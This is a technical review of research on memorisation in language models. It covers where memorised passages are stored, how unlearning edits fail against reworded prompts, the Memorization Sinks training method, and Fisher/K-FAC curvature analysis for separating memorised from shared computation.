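To test this, Álvarez Lucendo built artificial datasets in which a fixed rule determines each suffix token. In the simplest, the token depends only on the previous token and its position. In harder versions, it also depends on a token from a fixed place in the prefix, or from a place that changes with each position. The difficulty of the rule predicted how fast GPT-2-style models memorised the data. In natural text, adding unique identifiers, translating the prefixes and giving paraphrased prefixes the same suffix made no clear difference, perhaps because ordinary prose already contains many redundant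 clues.

The two findings don't conflict, because they concern different kinds of training. In the thesis's artificial experiments, the model trains only on the strings it must memorise, and only errors in the suffix count. Its main problem is telling the strings apart. Huang and colleagues' injected passages made up less than 0.04% of the training data, so the model had to retain them while learning from much other text. It could also predict much of an English passage without memorising it.

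Huang and colleagues take the difficulty of shuffled text as evidence that models don't simply recall passages by unique identifiers. This evidence is weaker than it looks because a shuffled passage keeps all the original's tokens, including its rare words.

### Which words depend on the prompt

If the prompt retrieved a stored passage whole, every word of the recital should depend on the prompt. Huang and colleagues tested this by patching in the residual stream from random texts, at one prompt position and one layer at a time. Their score for token $t$ amounts to

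$$d_t = 1 - \min_l p_l,$$

where $p_l$ is the share of replacements at location $l$ that leave the token unchanged. A score of 1 means that the token cannot survive without some part of the prompt. (The paper prints a maximum instead of a minimum, but this would pick out the location that matters least and does not fit the explanation beside it.)

Many tokens did not depend on the prompt in this way, and their share grew as the recital went on. These tokens followed ordinary grammar. For example, an object depended on the verb before it, and a closing bracket on the opening one. In passages without clear structure, tokens depended on more of the prompt, especially the rare words. The effect usually ran through the middle layers, where the residual stream carries information more abstract than which exact word appeared.

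This method probably underestimates how much depends on the prompt, because it misses any cue that two positions both carry.

The model can also recite a memorised passage from a prompt it never saw in training. It still completed the first sentence of *Harry Potter* correctly when the Dursleys were replaced with "Mr and Mrs Slytherin, of number twenty-one". But prompts similar in meaning to the original did not always work. "Mr and Mrs Weasley, residing at four Privet Drive" produced the original ending, whereas the Weasleys "of number four, Privet Drive" produced a sentence about them expecting their first child.

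### Moving activations between the two models

Huang and colleagues then copied activations from the treatment model into the control model while both processed the same prompt. They used the 160-million-weight models and about 2,000 memorised tokens. They excluded a quarter of these tokens because the control model predicted them correctly without ever having seen the passages.

Copying the last layer's activations made the control model produce the next memorised token 85% of the time. But copying activations at any single layer never made it continue the passage for four tokens, so the activations at the prompt do not contain the whole passage in a form the control model can use.

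They also asked how much of each layer's contribution the control model could compute with its own weights. For an MLP, they measured the share of memorised tokens produced under three conditions:

$$R = \frac{p_{\text{in}} - p_{\text{none}}}{p_{\text{out}} - p_{\text{none}}}.$$

For $p_{\text{in}}$, the control's own MLP receives the treatment model's input. For $p_{\text{out}}$, the treatment MLP's output replaces the control's. For $p_{\text{none}}$, the control MLP uses its own input. An $R$ of 1 means the control's weights work as well as the treatment model's. $R$ was above 50% in most layers, for both attention and MLPs, but only about 30% in the MLPs of layers 1 and 3 and the attention of layers 1 and 4.

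Huang and colleagues conclude that memorisation is intertwined with general language modelling. The low scores could also mean that the lower layers store the passage and the rest of the model uses its general language ability to process what they retrieve. The upper layers may only need to turn that information into words, which any copy of the model can do. The two models also started from identical weights and were then trained on nearly identical data, so most of their layers would behave alike wherever the passage was stored.

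Another of their experiments supports the same conclusion. When they froze the attention heads and trained only the MLPs, the model still memorised about 40 tokens of each passage, 80% of what it memorised when all its weights were trained. This worked when the passages appeared once in every 10,000 examples, but not when they appeared once in every 50,000. With enough repetition, then, the model can store a new passage in its MLPs and retrieve it using attention heads already trained on other text.

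### Recovering text after unlearning

Many prompts can make a model reproduce a memorised passage. This may explain the unlearning results mentioned earlier, where new prompts recovered text that had supposedly been removed. Huang and colleagues ran those tests on GPT-Neo 125M, using passages with a 50-token prefix and a 50-token suffix. They wrote about 1,000 new prompts for each passage. Some were shorter than the prefix or included up to 20 tokens of the suffix, and others replaced a word with a similar one.

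Of the three removal methods, gradient ascent trains the whole model to make the passage less likely, sparse fine-tuning is Stoehr and colleagues' edit of a few weights, and neuron pruning switches off the neurons that Hard Concrete selects. The figures are the average number of tokens the edited model still reproduced, taking the best result over all the new prompts of each kind:

| Method | Original prompt | Shortened or extended prompts | Reworded prompts |
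|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 19 | 35 | 31 |
| Sparse fine-tuning | 23 | 36 | 34 |
| Neuron pruning | 4 | 14 | 11 |

For gradient ascent and sparse fine-tuning, the share of passages the model could reproduce in full rose from 22% to 56%. Neuron pruning was better at preventing reproduction, but it often made the model repeat itself on the new prompts, so some of this effect may simply be due to damage to the model.

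The comparison favours the new prompts because it sets the best of many attempts against a single attempt. It also doesn't test how much a model that had never seen the passages could guess. However, one example is hard to explain as a lucky guess. After gradient ascent, the model garbled a long hexadecimal code when given the original prompt, but it produced the remaining 56 digits of the code perfectly when the prompt's first five characters were removed.

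A model may complete "thank you very" with "much" from its general knowledge of English, but it could not work out those digits that way, so the weights must still have held them. The example therefore counts against both the unlearning method and the strongest version of the reconstruction view.

### Why ordinary training mixes the two

In *Memorization Sinks*, Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2025) compared memorised text that resembles the rest of the training data with memorised text that does not. They trained a model of about 344 million weights on 20,000 short children's stories, each shown once. In one version of the data, they added 100 similar stories, each repeated 128 times. In another, they attached random tokens to the repeated stories. They tried to remove the repeated text with Hard Concrete and Integrated Gradients, two of the methods that Chang and colleagues had tested.

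Both methods damaged the model more when removing natural stories than when removing random tokens. The contrast was sharpest for Integrated Gradients, which removed the random tokens very effectively but was less effective on the stories. During training, the model's error fell on new and repeated stories at the same time, so memorisation did not happen in a separate phase.

This suggests that natural text is more entangled with general ability, but the setting makes entanglement especially likely because the model was trained only on children's stories and its general ability was tested on more of them. In a model trained on text from across the web, a software licence may have less in common with the text used to check for damage to general ability.

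Ghosal and colleagues support the finding with a theorem about a much simpler model, a network of two matrices with no activation function between them, so that together they act as a single matrix $W$. The input for the memorised passage has a part that carries meaning and a part that no other passage shares. Of the matrices that fit all the other data, $W^*$ has the smallest sum of squared entries, and it uses only the part that carries meaning. To memorise the passage, the network has to change its output for that passage by $\Delta$.

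If the network makes the whole change through the passage's private part, the matrix grows to

$$\lVert W_{\text{separate}}\rVert^2 = \lVert W^*\rVert^2 + \lVert\Delta\rVert^2.$$

If it spreads the change over the $k$ directions that $W^*$ already uses, plus one more, then

$$\lVert W_{\text{entangled}}\rVert^2 \le \lVert W^*\rVert^2 + \frac{2\lVert\Delta\rVert^2}{k}.$$

When $k$ is more than 2, the entangled solution is smaller than the fully separate one, because many small changes add less to a sum of squares than one large change does. On this network, gradient descent with very small steps and a suitable starting point is known to settle on the smallest matrix that fits the data, so it never settles on the fully separate one.

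The proof assumes that the error is squared error, that the existing directions are weak, and that $\Delta$ is at right angles to every output $W^*$ can produce. It also assumes that an entangled solution this efficient exists, without deriving this from any property of natural text. The theorem rules out complete separation only in a simplified network, and leaves open how much of a passage a real model might store separately. This is much narrower than Ghosal and colleagues' conclusion that entanglement is inherent to current training methods.

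### Reserving neurons for each passage

Ghosal and colleagues first tried to force a separation by letting repeated passages change only certain MLP neurons and all other text change only the rest. The resulting model predicted new stories worse than a normally trained one. Switching off the reserved neurons made its predictions even worse, by an amount that grew as training went on. Although only repeated text could change the reserved neurons, they were active on every text, so the other neurons had adjusted to their output.

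Their solution, also called Memorization Sinks, gives each passage an identifying number. In each MLP, 70% of the neurons are active for and learn from all text. The other 30% form a reserve. A fixed rule uses the passage's number to select 30% of the reserve neurons, the same ones every time the passage appears, and switches off the rest of the reserve. There are far more passages than reserve neurons, so each reserve neuron is used for many passages, but different passages usually get different combinations.

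This works because ordinary training repeatedly overwrites what a model has learned about one passage. Each text strengthens what it has in common with many others, while details of a single passage fade until it appears again. Those details last longer in the passage's reserve neurons, which are mostly switched off while the model learns from other text. Training then puts less pressure on the shared neurons to learn them. The shared neurons also cannot come to depend on any particular reserve neuron, because the selection of active reserve neurons keeps changing.

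After training, Ghosal and colleagues switched off the whole reserve. The small model still predicted new stories about as well as a normally trained one, and better than a model that had never seen the repeated stories. Its error on the repeated stories rose from almost zero to about 66% of the error of a model that had not memorised them. The researchers also trained models of 360 million and 1.7 billion weights, mostly on web text plus some repeated stories. In these models, switching off the reserve closed at least half of the gap between the error on repeated stories and the error on new ones.

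So a model can learn general skills from a repeated passage and keep much of the memorised detail in separate neurons, with little loss of performance. Ordinary training mixes the two because nothing in it keeps them apart. The separation is incomplete, since the neurons that remain after the separate ones are removed predict the repeated stories better than a model that never memorised them. Ghosal and colleagues measured error rather than exact recital, and left for future work the question of whether determined prompting could recover the text.

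The method depends on recognising when a passage repeats. It still worked when 10% of repeats had the wrong number, but worked much worse when half did.

### How other text overwrites a memory

Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models*, looked for this overwriting in the original training of Pythia. They worked out how much one training update changes the model's error on a given passage. The contribution of a training text is

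$$-\lVert\Phi\rVert\,\lVert u\rVert\cos(\Phi, u),$$

where $u$ is the change that the text makes to the weights and $\Phi$ is the direction in which the error on the passage rises fastest, averaged over the update. In their sign convention, the update subtracts $u$ from the weights. The cosine, which they call alignment, is positive if the text helps the model predict the passage, negative if it hurts, and zero if it makes no difference.

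The researchers compared 32 recited passages with 32 recollected ones, again separating the two groups at five copies in the training data. They added 64 passages that the model had not memorised, and left out code and repeating patterns. Pythia's developers did not save everything needed to reproduce the original updates, so the researchers simulated them at a series of saved checkpoints.

In the 1-billion-weight model, training on a memorised passage helped that passage more directly than usual. The alignment was 0.3 to 0.4 for recited passages and about 0.25 for recollected ones, compared with 0.18 for other passages. The effect was strongest in the lower layers and in the MLPs. The two kinds of memorised passage differed more in how other training text affected them. It worked against recited passages from early in training, again mainly in the lower layers, but had almost no average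 effect on recollected ones. Eichin and colleagues conclude that recited passages need many copies because other text keeps overwriting them, while recollected passages lie in directions that other text hardly affects.

This could also explain how a passage stays memorised with few copies, which Huang and colleagues' results suggest is unlikely. Alternatively, the model may have seen the passage repeated in near-copies. The counts cover only exact copies of the 32-token suffix, and recollected passages often have many near-copies with different spacing or wording.

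By training step 10,000 of about 143,000, the model correctly predicted over 80% of the tokens in passages it would eventually memorise. Its score on a standard grammar test levelled off at around the same time. This fits Ghosal and colleagues' observation that memorisation and general language learning proceed together.

However, the removal experiments seem to favour dedicated weights. Eichin and colleagues added up each weight's contribution to learning the 64 memorised passages, then zeroed the weights with the largest totals. Zeroing fewer than 20,000 weights, about 0.002% of those outside the input embeddings, stopped the model from reciting any of the passages. The smaller removals raised error on the other passages by less than 0.1. In the same model, disabling one attention head in the lowest layer left only 5 of the 32 recited passages and 1 of the 32 recollected ones intact.

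The attention head is unlikely to be a dedicated store. Disabling it raised the error on other text by about 0.25 (a 28% increase in perplexity), which is easily enough to disrupt exact recital. The same search found no such head in models of 1.4 billion weights or more. The scattered weights are harder to rule out, but the researchers chose them using the same 64 passages on which they tested the result, and say the effect on other predictions remains unclear. As with the earlier edits, the weights may be necessary for recital without containing the text.

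### Shared weights, different directions

A memorised passage can use the same weights as ordinary text but depend on them in a different way. Suppose part of a model computes $w_1a + w_2b$ from inputs $a$ and $b$ and weights $w_1$ and $w_2$. If $a$ and $b$ are always equal in ordinary text, the result there depends only on $w_1 + w_2$. If $b = -a$ in a memorised passage, the result depends only on $w_1 - w_2$. Setting either weight to zero would harm both, but raising $w_1$ and lowering $w_2$ by the same amount would change the result only for the memorised passage.

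In this example, one direction in the space of weights is specific to the passage, although neither weight is on its own, so both views can be partly right. Switching off neurons or individual weights would disrupt the passage and everything else together, while changing combinations of weights might separate them. Ghosal and colleagues' theorem allows this because it rules out only a memory that lies entirely in a private direction.

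Real text only partly fits the example. Eichin and colleagues' recollected passages come closest, because updates from other text are on average at right angles to the directions those passages depend on. Recited passages don't fit, because ordinary text keeps changing the weights in ways that make the model worse at reproducing them. So any difference in direction is probably an average one, with memorised text relying more heavily on combinations of weights that ordinary text uses little. The curvature edit by Merullo and colleagues requires only this kind of difference, so it can work even if no weight is used solely for memorised text.

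## Why does averaging loss curvature over many texts separate memorised from shared computation?

Averaging separates the two because changing weights used in shared computation affects the model's error on nearly every text, while changing weights that serve one memorised passage may ruin that passage but hardly affects the average over thousands of texts. Researchers can therefore look for combinations of weights that matter little for ordinary text, without knowing which passages a model has memorised. In real models, the separation is only partial.

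### Curvature along a direction in weight space

Training reduces the loss, which for one token is $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gives to the correct token. The loss is 0.69 if $p$ is 0.5 and 0.01 if $p$ is 0.99. Now treat all the weights as one long list $\theta$. A direction $d$ is a recipe for changing many weights together, such as raising $w_1$ and lowering $w_2$ by the same amount. After a small step of size $\varepsilon$ along $d$, the loss is approximately

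$$L(\theta + \varepsilon d) \approx L(\theta) + \varepsilon\, \nabla L^\top d + \tfrac{1}{2}\varepsilon^2\, d^\top H d.$$

$\nabla L$ is the gradient, and $H$ is the Hessian, a square table of second derivatives that shows how the slope for each weight changes when another weight moves. Near the end of training, the average gradient is close to zero, so the change in loss comes mainly from the last term. The number $d^\top H d$ is the curvature along $d$. A step of 0.1 raises the loss by 0.005 if the curvature is 1, and by 0.25 if it is 50.

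The eigenvectors of the Hessian are perpendicular directions whose effects on the loss add up, and the eigenvalue of each is the curvature along it. In the earlier two-weight example, ordinary text depended only on $w_1 + w_2$, so its loss curves when both weights rise together and is flat when one rises as much as the other falls. The loss on the memorised passage is flat in the first direction and curves in the second.

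A weight matrix with 4,000 inputs and 10,000 outputs has 40 million weights, so its Hessian has 1.6 quadrillion entries, which is too many to store, let alone find eigenvectors for. The Hessian of a neural network can also have negative eigenvalues, which can't measure how much a direction matters. *Under the Influence* (2026), an evaluation of methods for tracing a model's predictions to its training data, cites these two problems as the reason for using the Fisher information instead.

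### From the Hessian to the Fisher information

Fisher information measures how much the model's predictions change when its weights do, whether or not the predictions are right. For $N$ inputs $x_i$ it is

$$F = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{c} p(c \mid x_i)\, s_{ic}\, s_{ic}^\top, \qquad s_{ic} = \nabla_\theta \log p(c \mid x_i),$$

where $c$ runs over every token that could come next. Along a direction $d$, each input contributes a weighted average of $(s_{ic}^\top d)^2$, which cannot be negative.

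It may seem odd that squared first derivatives can measure curvature. The reason is that differentiating $\log p$ twice gives

$$\nabla^2 \log p = \frac{\nabla^2 p}{p} - (\nabla \log p)(\nabla \log p)^\top.$$

When we average this over all possible tokens, weighting each by its probability, the first term becomes the second derivative of the sum of the probabilities. That sum is always one, so the term is zero. The Fisher information is therefore the average Hessian of $-\log p$, provided the tokens come from the model's own predictions.

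A common shortcut for estimating the Fisher matrix uses the token that actually came next in the text. *Limitations of the Empirical Fisher Approximation for Natural Gradient Descent* (2019) distinguishes this "empirical" Fisher from the true Fisher, because the terms cancel only under the model's own distribution. Merullo and colleagues sample tokens from the model's predictions, as the true Fisher requires.

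### Sharp for one text, flat on average

Earlier research had linked memorisation to high curvature. Goodfire's explanation is that a slight change to the weights behind an exact memory breaks it, while a general rule still works after such a change. Surprisingly, then, Merullo and colleagues look for memorised text in the directions with the lowest curvature.

The Fisher information is an average of one matrix per text, so the curvature along a direction is the average of the curvatures for the individual texts. Suppose the average covers 10,000 texts:

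| Direction | Curvature for each text that uses it | Texts that use it | Average curvature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared by all texts | 1 | 10,000 | 1 |
| Used by one memorised text | 50 | 1 | 0.005 |
| Used by a memorised text with 500 copies | 50 | 500 | 2.5 |

For the single memorised text, the loss curves 50 times as sharply along that text's own direction as along the shared one. Averaged over many texts, however, the loss curves only 1/200 as sharply along that text's direction as along the shared one.

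*Fisher information and the geometry of memorization in neural networks* (Bernstein, Goddard and colleagues, 2026) reports that averaging suppresses the sharp directions of individual examples by a factor of about one over the number of examples. This is more accurate than Merullo and colleagues' statement that these directions "largely cancel in the average", since no text contributes negative curvature. The suppressed curvature can still be large in total. If each of the 10,000 texts had a private direction with a curvature of 50, none of those directions would have an average curvature above 0.005, but together they would add up to 50, far more than the shared direction.

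### What should happen to heavily repeated passages

The exception in the last row of the table follows from the argument. A passage repeated often enough should look like shared computation, and its direction should move up the curvature spectrum. The recited passages described earlier, which have at least six duplicates in the training data, should therefore rank higher on average than recollected ones.

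How far they move depends on their share of the texts in the average. To match the shared direction in this example, a passage must make up 2% of the sample. Merullo and colleagues computed their statistics from about 20 million tokens, or roughly 39,000 sequences of 512 tokens, so a passage would need to appear in nearly 800 sequences. Most memorised passages appear far less often. Huang and colleagues found that nearly all memorised text occurs more than once per 5 million sequences. A passage that occurs at that rate would probably not be in the sample, so its direction would have only the curvature that other texts give it.

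Realistically, then, most memorised passages should stay low in the spectrum, even with hundreds of copies, while boilerplate found all over the web should rank higher. The evidence so far is anecdotal. After Merullo and colleagues deleted low-curvature components from two OLMo-2 models, both still continued the opening of the US Constitution correctly. But the larger model no longer completed "Lorem Ipsum" with the usual explanation that it is dummy text, although that explanation must also be very common online. A proper test would group memorised passages by number of copies and compare where each group falls in the spectrum.

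Measuring the curvature of one example at a time would not settle the question. *Loss Curvature as a Sampling-Free Proxy for Memorization in Diffusion Models* (2026), which studies image generators, finds that curvature around a training image does not reflect how many copies of it were in the training data. It measures how the loss changes when the image changes and the weights stay fixed. Some of the earlier evidence that memorised examples have high curvature, including work by Isha Garg and colleagues and by Deepak Ravikumar and colleagues, also concerns changes to the input. Merullo and colleagues consider the distinction unimportant for their purposes. But a model can be sensitive to changes in its input without being equally sensitive to changes in its weights, so these studies don't establish the figure of 50 in the table or anything close to it.

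### How K-FAC makes the calculation possible

The Fisher information has as many entries as the Hessian, so it needs an approximation too. Martens and Grosse developed K-FAC in *Optimizing Neural Networks with Kronecker-factored Approximate Curvature* (2015) to speed up training. Merullo and colleagues use it to decompose a model that is already trained.

Consider a single weight matrix $W$ that turns an input vector $a$ into an output $Wa$. Let $g$ be the gradient of the loss with respect to that output. If weight $W_{ij}$ moves slightly, output $i$ moves in proportion to $a_j$, so the gradient for that weight is $g_i a_j$. Written as one long vector, the gradient for the whole matrix is $g \otimes a$, which contains every product of an entry of $g$ and an entry of $a$. The part of the Fisher information that belongs to $W$ is then

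$$F_W = \mathbb{E}\left[(g \otimes a)(g \otimes a)^\top\right] = \mathbb{E}\left[gg^\top \otimes aa^\top\right] \approx \mathbb{E}\left[gg^\top\right] \otimes \mathbb{E}\left[aa^\top\right] = G \otimes A.$$

The symbol $\otimes$ means the Kronecker product, which multiplies each entry of the first matrix by the whole of the second. The approximation averages the two parts separately, as if inputs and gradients were statistically independent. For the matrix with 4,000 inputs and 10,000 outputs, $G$ and $A$ together have 116 million entries instead of 1.6 quadrillion.

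The eigenvectors also come cheaply. If $u_i$ is an eigenvector of $G$ with eigenvalue $\lambda_i$, and $v_j$ is an eigenvector of $A$ with eigenvalue $\mu_j$, then

$$(G \otimes A)(u_i \otimes v_j) = \lambda_i \mu_j\,(u_i \otimes v_j).$$

Arranged as a matrix of the same shape as $W$, this eigenvector is $u_i v_j^\top$. It is a very simple matrix, of rank one: it measures how much of the pattern $v_j$ is in the input and adds that much of $u_i$ to the output. The original matrix is a weighted sum of all such components,

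$$W = \sum_{i,j} C_{ij}\, u_i v_j^\top, \qquad C_{ij} = u_i^\top W v_j.$$

Sorting the components by $\lambda_i\mu_j$ gives the curvature spectrum. If $G$ has eigenvalues 10 and 0.1 and $A$ has eigenvalues 5 and 0.2, the four components have curvatures of 50, 2, 0.5 and 0.02. A component ranks high when its input pattern is common and the model's predictions are sensitive to its output. It ranks lowest when neither is true.

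The independence assumption can distort this order. Suppose a pattern from a software licence appears in the input at one token position in 10,000, and the component's output affects the predictions only at that position. If both squared values are 1 there and zero elsewhere, the true average curvature is one in 10,000. K-FAC multiplies the two averages and gets one in 100 million. It therefore ranks rare, self-contained computations even lower than averaging alone would. Conversely, it ranks a component too high when its input pattern and its effect on the predictions are both common but rarely coincide.

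A refinement called EK-FAC keeps K-FAC's eigenvectors but doesn't compute their eigenvalues as products. *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation* (2024) describes it as more accurate. Merullo and colleagues use plain K-FAC. They warn that the smallest eigenvalues may also have numerical errors, but they don't think this affects their weight edit.

Curvature describes how the loss responds to small weight changes, but deleting a component is a large change. The quadratic formula predicts that deletion raises the loss by about $\tfrac{1}{2}\lambda_i\mu_j C_{ij}^2$, which depends on the component's size in $W$ as well as on curvature. For a large enough change, the formula may be wrong. Bernstein and colleagues point out this mismatch and suggest that large changes along flat directions may still alter the model's behaviour very little, but they do not settle the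 question.

### Activation ratios in OLMo-2

Merullo and colleagues first checked whether memorised text uses the flat end of the spectrum more than other text does. They collected $A$ and $G$ for the MLP matrices of the 7-billion-weight OLMo-2, using text from the model's training mixtures. They then compared how strongly memorised and clean (non-memorised) text activated each part of the spectrum. For a component $C$, their measure is

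$$\frac{\lVert C x_{\text{mem}} \rVert}{\lVert C x_{\text{clean}} \rVert},$$

where the two $x$ vectors are inputs to the same MLP matrix.

At the input to the layer-22 MLP, the bottom half of the spectrum was on average 23.1% more active on memorised text than on clean text, while the top tenth was 26% more active on clean text. In the bands between them, activity on clean text relative to memorised text fell steadily towards the bottom, as expected.

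Singular value decomposition also splits a matrix into rank-one components, but it uses only the weights and orders the components by how strongly the matrix amplifies each input pattern. In the same comparison, singular vectors distinguished the two kinds of text in a few places, such as the gate projection around layer 20, but the bands were not in a consistent order. In the last layer, the top tenth was 26% more active on memorised text. This is not surprising, because a component can be strong without being widely used.

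The differences in OLMo-2 are modest. Clean text also activates the bottom half, and memorised text also activates the top tenth. The comparison also uses less of the curvature theory than it appears to, because Merullo and colleagues measured only how strongly each input matched the eigenvectors of $A$ and used gradients only to order those eigenvectors. Gradients can make little difference to that order, because an input pattern with a larger $\mu_j$ gives a larger product with every $\lambda_i$.

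The result therefore shows mainly that memorised text produces less common input patterns than clean text does. Unusual text that the model has not memorised might also produce them. A stronger comparison would match each memorised licence or web template with a similar one that the model cannot reproduce verbatim.

Text that isn't memorised can also produce uncommon activation patterns. Li, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training*, examined the vector that OLMo-2 7B produces in its last layer. Removing the ten directions in which this vector varies most lowered the model's accuracy on SciQ, a set of multiple-choice science questions, only from 97.0% to 96.6%. Keeping only the top 50 directions cut accuracy to 30.8%. Fifty directions are far fewer than a tenth of the total, and this is a different part of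 the model, but the experiment shows that answering ordinary questions can depend heavily on directions that each account for little of the vector's variation.

Merullo and colleagues found a much larger difference in image classifiers trained with 10% random labels, which the models could learn only by memorising them. In the last layer, the top tenth of the spectrum was more than twice as active on clean images as on memorised ones. The separation generally became sharper with more weight decay, a penalty on large weights during training. The researchers averaged in the same way for every model, so the separation must also depend on how training arranges the weights.

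### A test with exact Fisher matrices

Bernstein and colleagues avoided the K-FAC approximation by using networks small enough to compute each layer's Fisher matrix exactly. Their main network was ResNet-20, an image classifier, which they trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. They forced the network to memorise in two ways. In one version, they added 500 images of random noise, about 1% of the training set, with random class labels. In the other, they gave 10% of the real images a wrong label. Both networks reached 100% accuracy on their training data.

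The researchers then kept only the top $k$ eigenvectors in a layer, removed the rest of that layer's weights, and tested the network. In the first layer of the network trained with noise images, keeping about 45 eigenvectors gave almost full accuracy on real photographs, both new and from the training set, but less than 30% on the memorised noise. In the last layer, accuracy on all three sets rose together as $k$ increased, so no choice of $k$ removed the noise while keeping the photographs. The network had apparently converted both into the same kind of representation by that layer.

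How well wrongly labelled images separated from correctly labelled ones depended on which images went into the average. In a convolutional layer near the end of the network, a Fisher matrix computed only from correctly labelled images separated the two groups well. Adding the wrongly labelled images made the separation much weaker. When Bernstein and colleagues combined all the layers into one spectrum, the separation largely disappeared. The first layer showed some separation with or without the wrongly labelled images.

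The collapse suggests that some directions are common to many mislabelled images. If each image had its own direction, adding these images to the average should have made little difference, because each would have been diluted separately. In the earlier example, a direction with a curvature of 50 for 1,000 of the 10,000 texts would average 5 and rank above the shared direction.

This may be less of a problem for language models, which memorise a far smaller share of their training text. It would matter more if a researcher computed the average from data full of licences and web templates. Removing such text first might give a cleaner spectrum, but it would require finding much of the memorised text in advance, which the method is meant to avoid.

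### How many examples use each direction

Bernstein and colleagues also measured how widely the training images share each eigenvector. If $c_i^k$ is the curvature that image $i$ contributes along eigenvector $k$, the participation ratio over $n$ images is

$$\Psi^k = \frac{\left(\sum_i c_i^k\right)^2}{n \sum_i \left(c_i^k\right)^2}.$$

It equals 1 if all the images contribute equally, $1/n$ if only one contributes, and 0.5 if half contribute equally and the rest contribute nothing.

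In the first layer of the network trained with noise images, the ratio fell about tenfold from the top of the spectrum to the bottom. Real photographs dominated the top and noise images were concentrated at the bottom, as the averaging argument predicts. But in the network trained with wrong labels, correctly and incorrectly labelled images contributed in a constant proportion across the spectrum. Keeping the top eigenvectors still favoured correct labels in that network's first layer, so a simple division between images can't explain why it worked there.

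Even the noise images shared directions. The first layer of a standard ResNet-20 has 16 filters, each covering 3 × 3 pixels in three colours, for a total of 432 weights, so it could not give each of 500 noise images a separate direction. The overlap also appeared when the researchers computed the Fisher matrix for one memorised noise image and removed its top nine eigenvectors, which are its sharpest directions. Accuracy on the whole noise set fell from 100% to 75.6% on average, while accuracy on the training photographs did not change.

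Removing the sharpest directions of one mislabelled photograph had almost no effect on the others, which kept 99.8% of their wrong labels. Noise images resemble one another much more than photographs do, which may be why their sharpest directions overlap. It is unclear whether texts as different as a licence and a psalm are more like the photographs or the noise images.

### Memorised tasks and a solvable model

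In another experiment, Bernstein and colleagues trained a tiny three-layer transformer on sequences of number problems. Each sequence followed a hidden rule, $y = w^\top x$, which the model had to work out from examples to predict the next $y$. Training used a limited set of rules. The model first learned to handle new rules, then got worse at them as it memorised the training rules.

Keeping only the top Fisher eigenvectors of the second layer's MLP partly reversed this. The model became worse at the memorised rules but better at new ones, closing about half the gap to its best earlier performance. The same operation on an attention layer made it worse at both. This fits Merullo and colleagues' decision to edit only MLPs, but the other two MLPs didn't show the effect either, so it doesn't show that memorisation lies in MLPs generally.

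Bernstein and colleagues explained the effect mathematically with a "barcode" model, a linear regression with two kinds of input. The $r$ informative features predict the correct label. The other $d$ features are random numbers, unrelated to the label but different for every example, like a barcode. Some training labels are wrong. When the number of examples $n$ is limited, the barcodes correlate slightly with these errors by chance, so the regression uses them to fit the errors.

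Deleting the barcode coefficients after training reduces the expected error on new examples by

$$\Delta R = \operatorname{Tr}(\Sigma_\xi)\,\frac{d}{n - r - d - 1},$$

where $\operatorname{Tr}(\Sigma_\xi)$ is the total variance of the label noise. With 100 barcode features, 10 informative ones and 1,000 examples, the improvement is about 11% of that variance. With 10,000 examples, it is about 1%, because a chance correlation is harder to find in more data.

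A researcher editing a real network doesn't know which features are barcodes and has to choose by curvature. For this model, the curvature along a feature is its variance, which is 1 for each barcode feature. An informative feature with variance $\mu_j^2$ stands out clearly only if

$$\mu_j^2 > 1 + \sqrt{\frac{d}{n-r}},$$

which is about 1.32 in the example with 1,000 examples. Below this threshold, the eigenvectors mix useful information with barcodes, and deleting the low-ranked ones loses both. If few labels are wrong, it is best to delete nothing. If many are wrong, the best result comes from deleting some but not all of the low-ranked eigenvectors. This is a reason to expect a curvature edit of a language model to damage rare but useful abilities along with memorised text.

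The barcode model shows what happens when informative features have more variance than the ones used for memorisation. It assumes this difference, so it can't explain why a trained transformer would have it.

### Is it rarity or confidence?

Memorised directions might be flat for a reason unrelated to averaging. When a model recites a passage, it usually gives each token a probability close to 1, and such predictions contribute very little Fisher information.

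Suppose the model is choosing between two tokens and gives the first a probability of $p$. A single score decides between them. If the sampled token is the first, the derivative of its log probability with respect to the score is $1-p$. If it is the second, the derivative is $-p$. The average square is

$$p(1-p)^2 + (1-p)p^2 = p(1-p).$$

The value of $p(1-p)$ is 0.24 when $p$ is 0.6 but only about 0.01 when $p$ is 0.99. If the score is equally sensitive to the weights in both cases, the confident prediction contributes about 24 times less curvature.

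This casts doubt on the assumption that a memorised passage has a curvature of 50. If a clean text at 60% confidence has a curvature of 1, a memorised one at 99% reaches 50 only if its score is about 35 times as sensitive to the weights. Stoehr and colleagues found that gradients are smaller overall for memorised paragraphs, which also suggests that confidence keeps the curvature of many memorised passages fairly low. However, they measured gradients for the actual next token, not the Fisher information.

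The model's confidence would also change the prediction for repeated passages. If the figure of 50 applied at 60% confidence, it would fall to about 2 at 99%. Even with 500 copies among 10,000 texts, the average would be about 0.1, well below that of the shared direction. A passage that the model recites with near certainty could remain in the flat region however often it appears in ordinary training data.

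But confidence cannot be the whole explanation. The activation ratios in OLMo-2 compare patterns in a layer's input, and $A$ contains no gradients or probabilities. In Bernstein and colleagues' experiment with number problems, memorised rules still depended on low-ranked eigenvectors, although the model predicts a number and has no class probabilities. For squared error, the usual loss in such problems, the Fisher formula in *Kronecker-Factored Approximate Curvature for Physics-Informed Neural Networks* (2024) contains only the sensitivity of the outputs to the weights.

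Rarity and confidence probably both contribute in a language model, with confidence acting through $G$. Their effects could be separated by comparing memorised tokens with clean tokens that the model predicts just as confidently, such as "much" after "thank you very". If the memorised tokens still relied more on flat components, confidence would not be the reason. Neither Merullo and colleagues nor Bernstein and colleagues report this comparison.

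### A shared region without a shared direction

Goodfire concludes that large collections of memorised text "live in a common region of the curvature spectrum". The evidence supports this as an average tendency, which is a much weaker claim than saying that memorised texts use the same direction in weight space.

The bottom half of the spectrum for a matrix with 40 million weights contains 20 million components, so a licence and a psalm can both rely on that half without using any of the same components. Similarly, all the examples in the barcode model use the same block of $d$ features, but when $d = 100$, the barcodes of two examples typically have a cosine of only about ±0.1, so they are nearly at right angles.

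Individual components in the flat region may not correspond to individual passages either. Where many directions have almost the same average curvature, the data barely determine which eigenvectors K-FAC finds, so it may return mixtures of directions that different passages use. A licence and a psalm might therefore activate the same component only because of the method, without sharing any computation.

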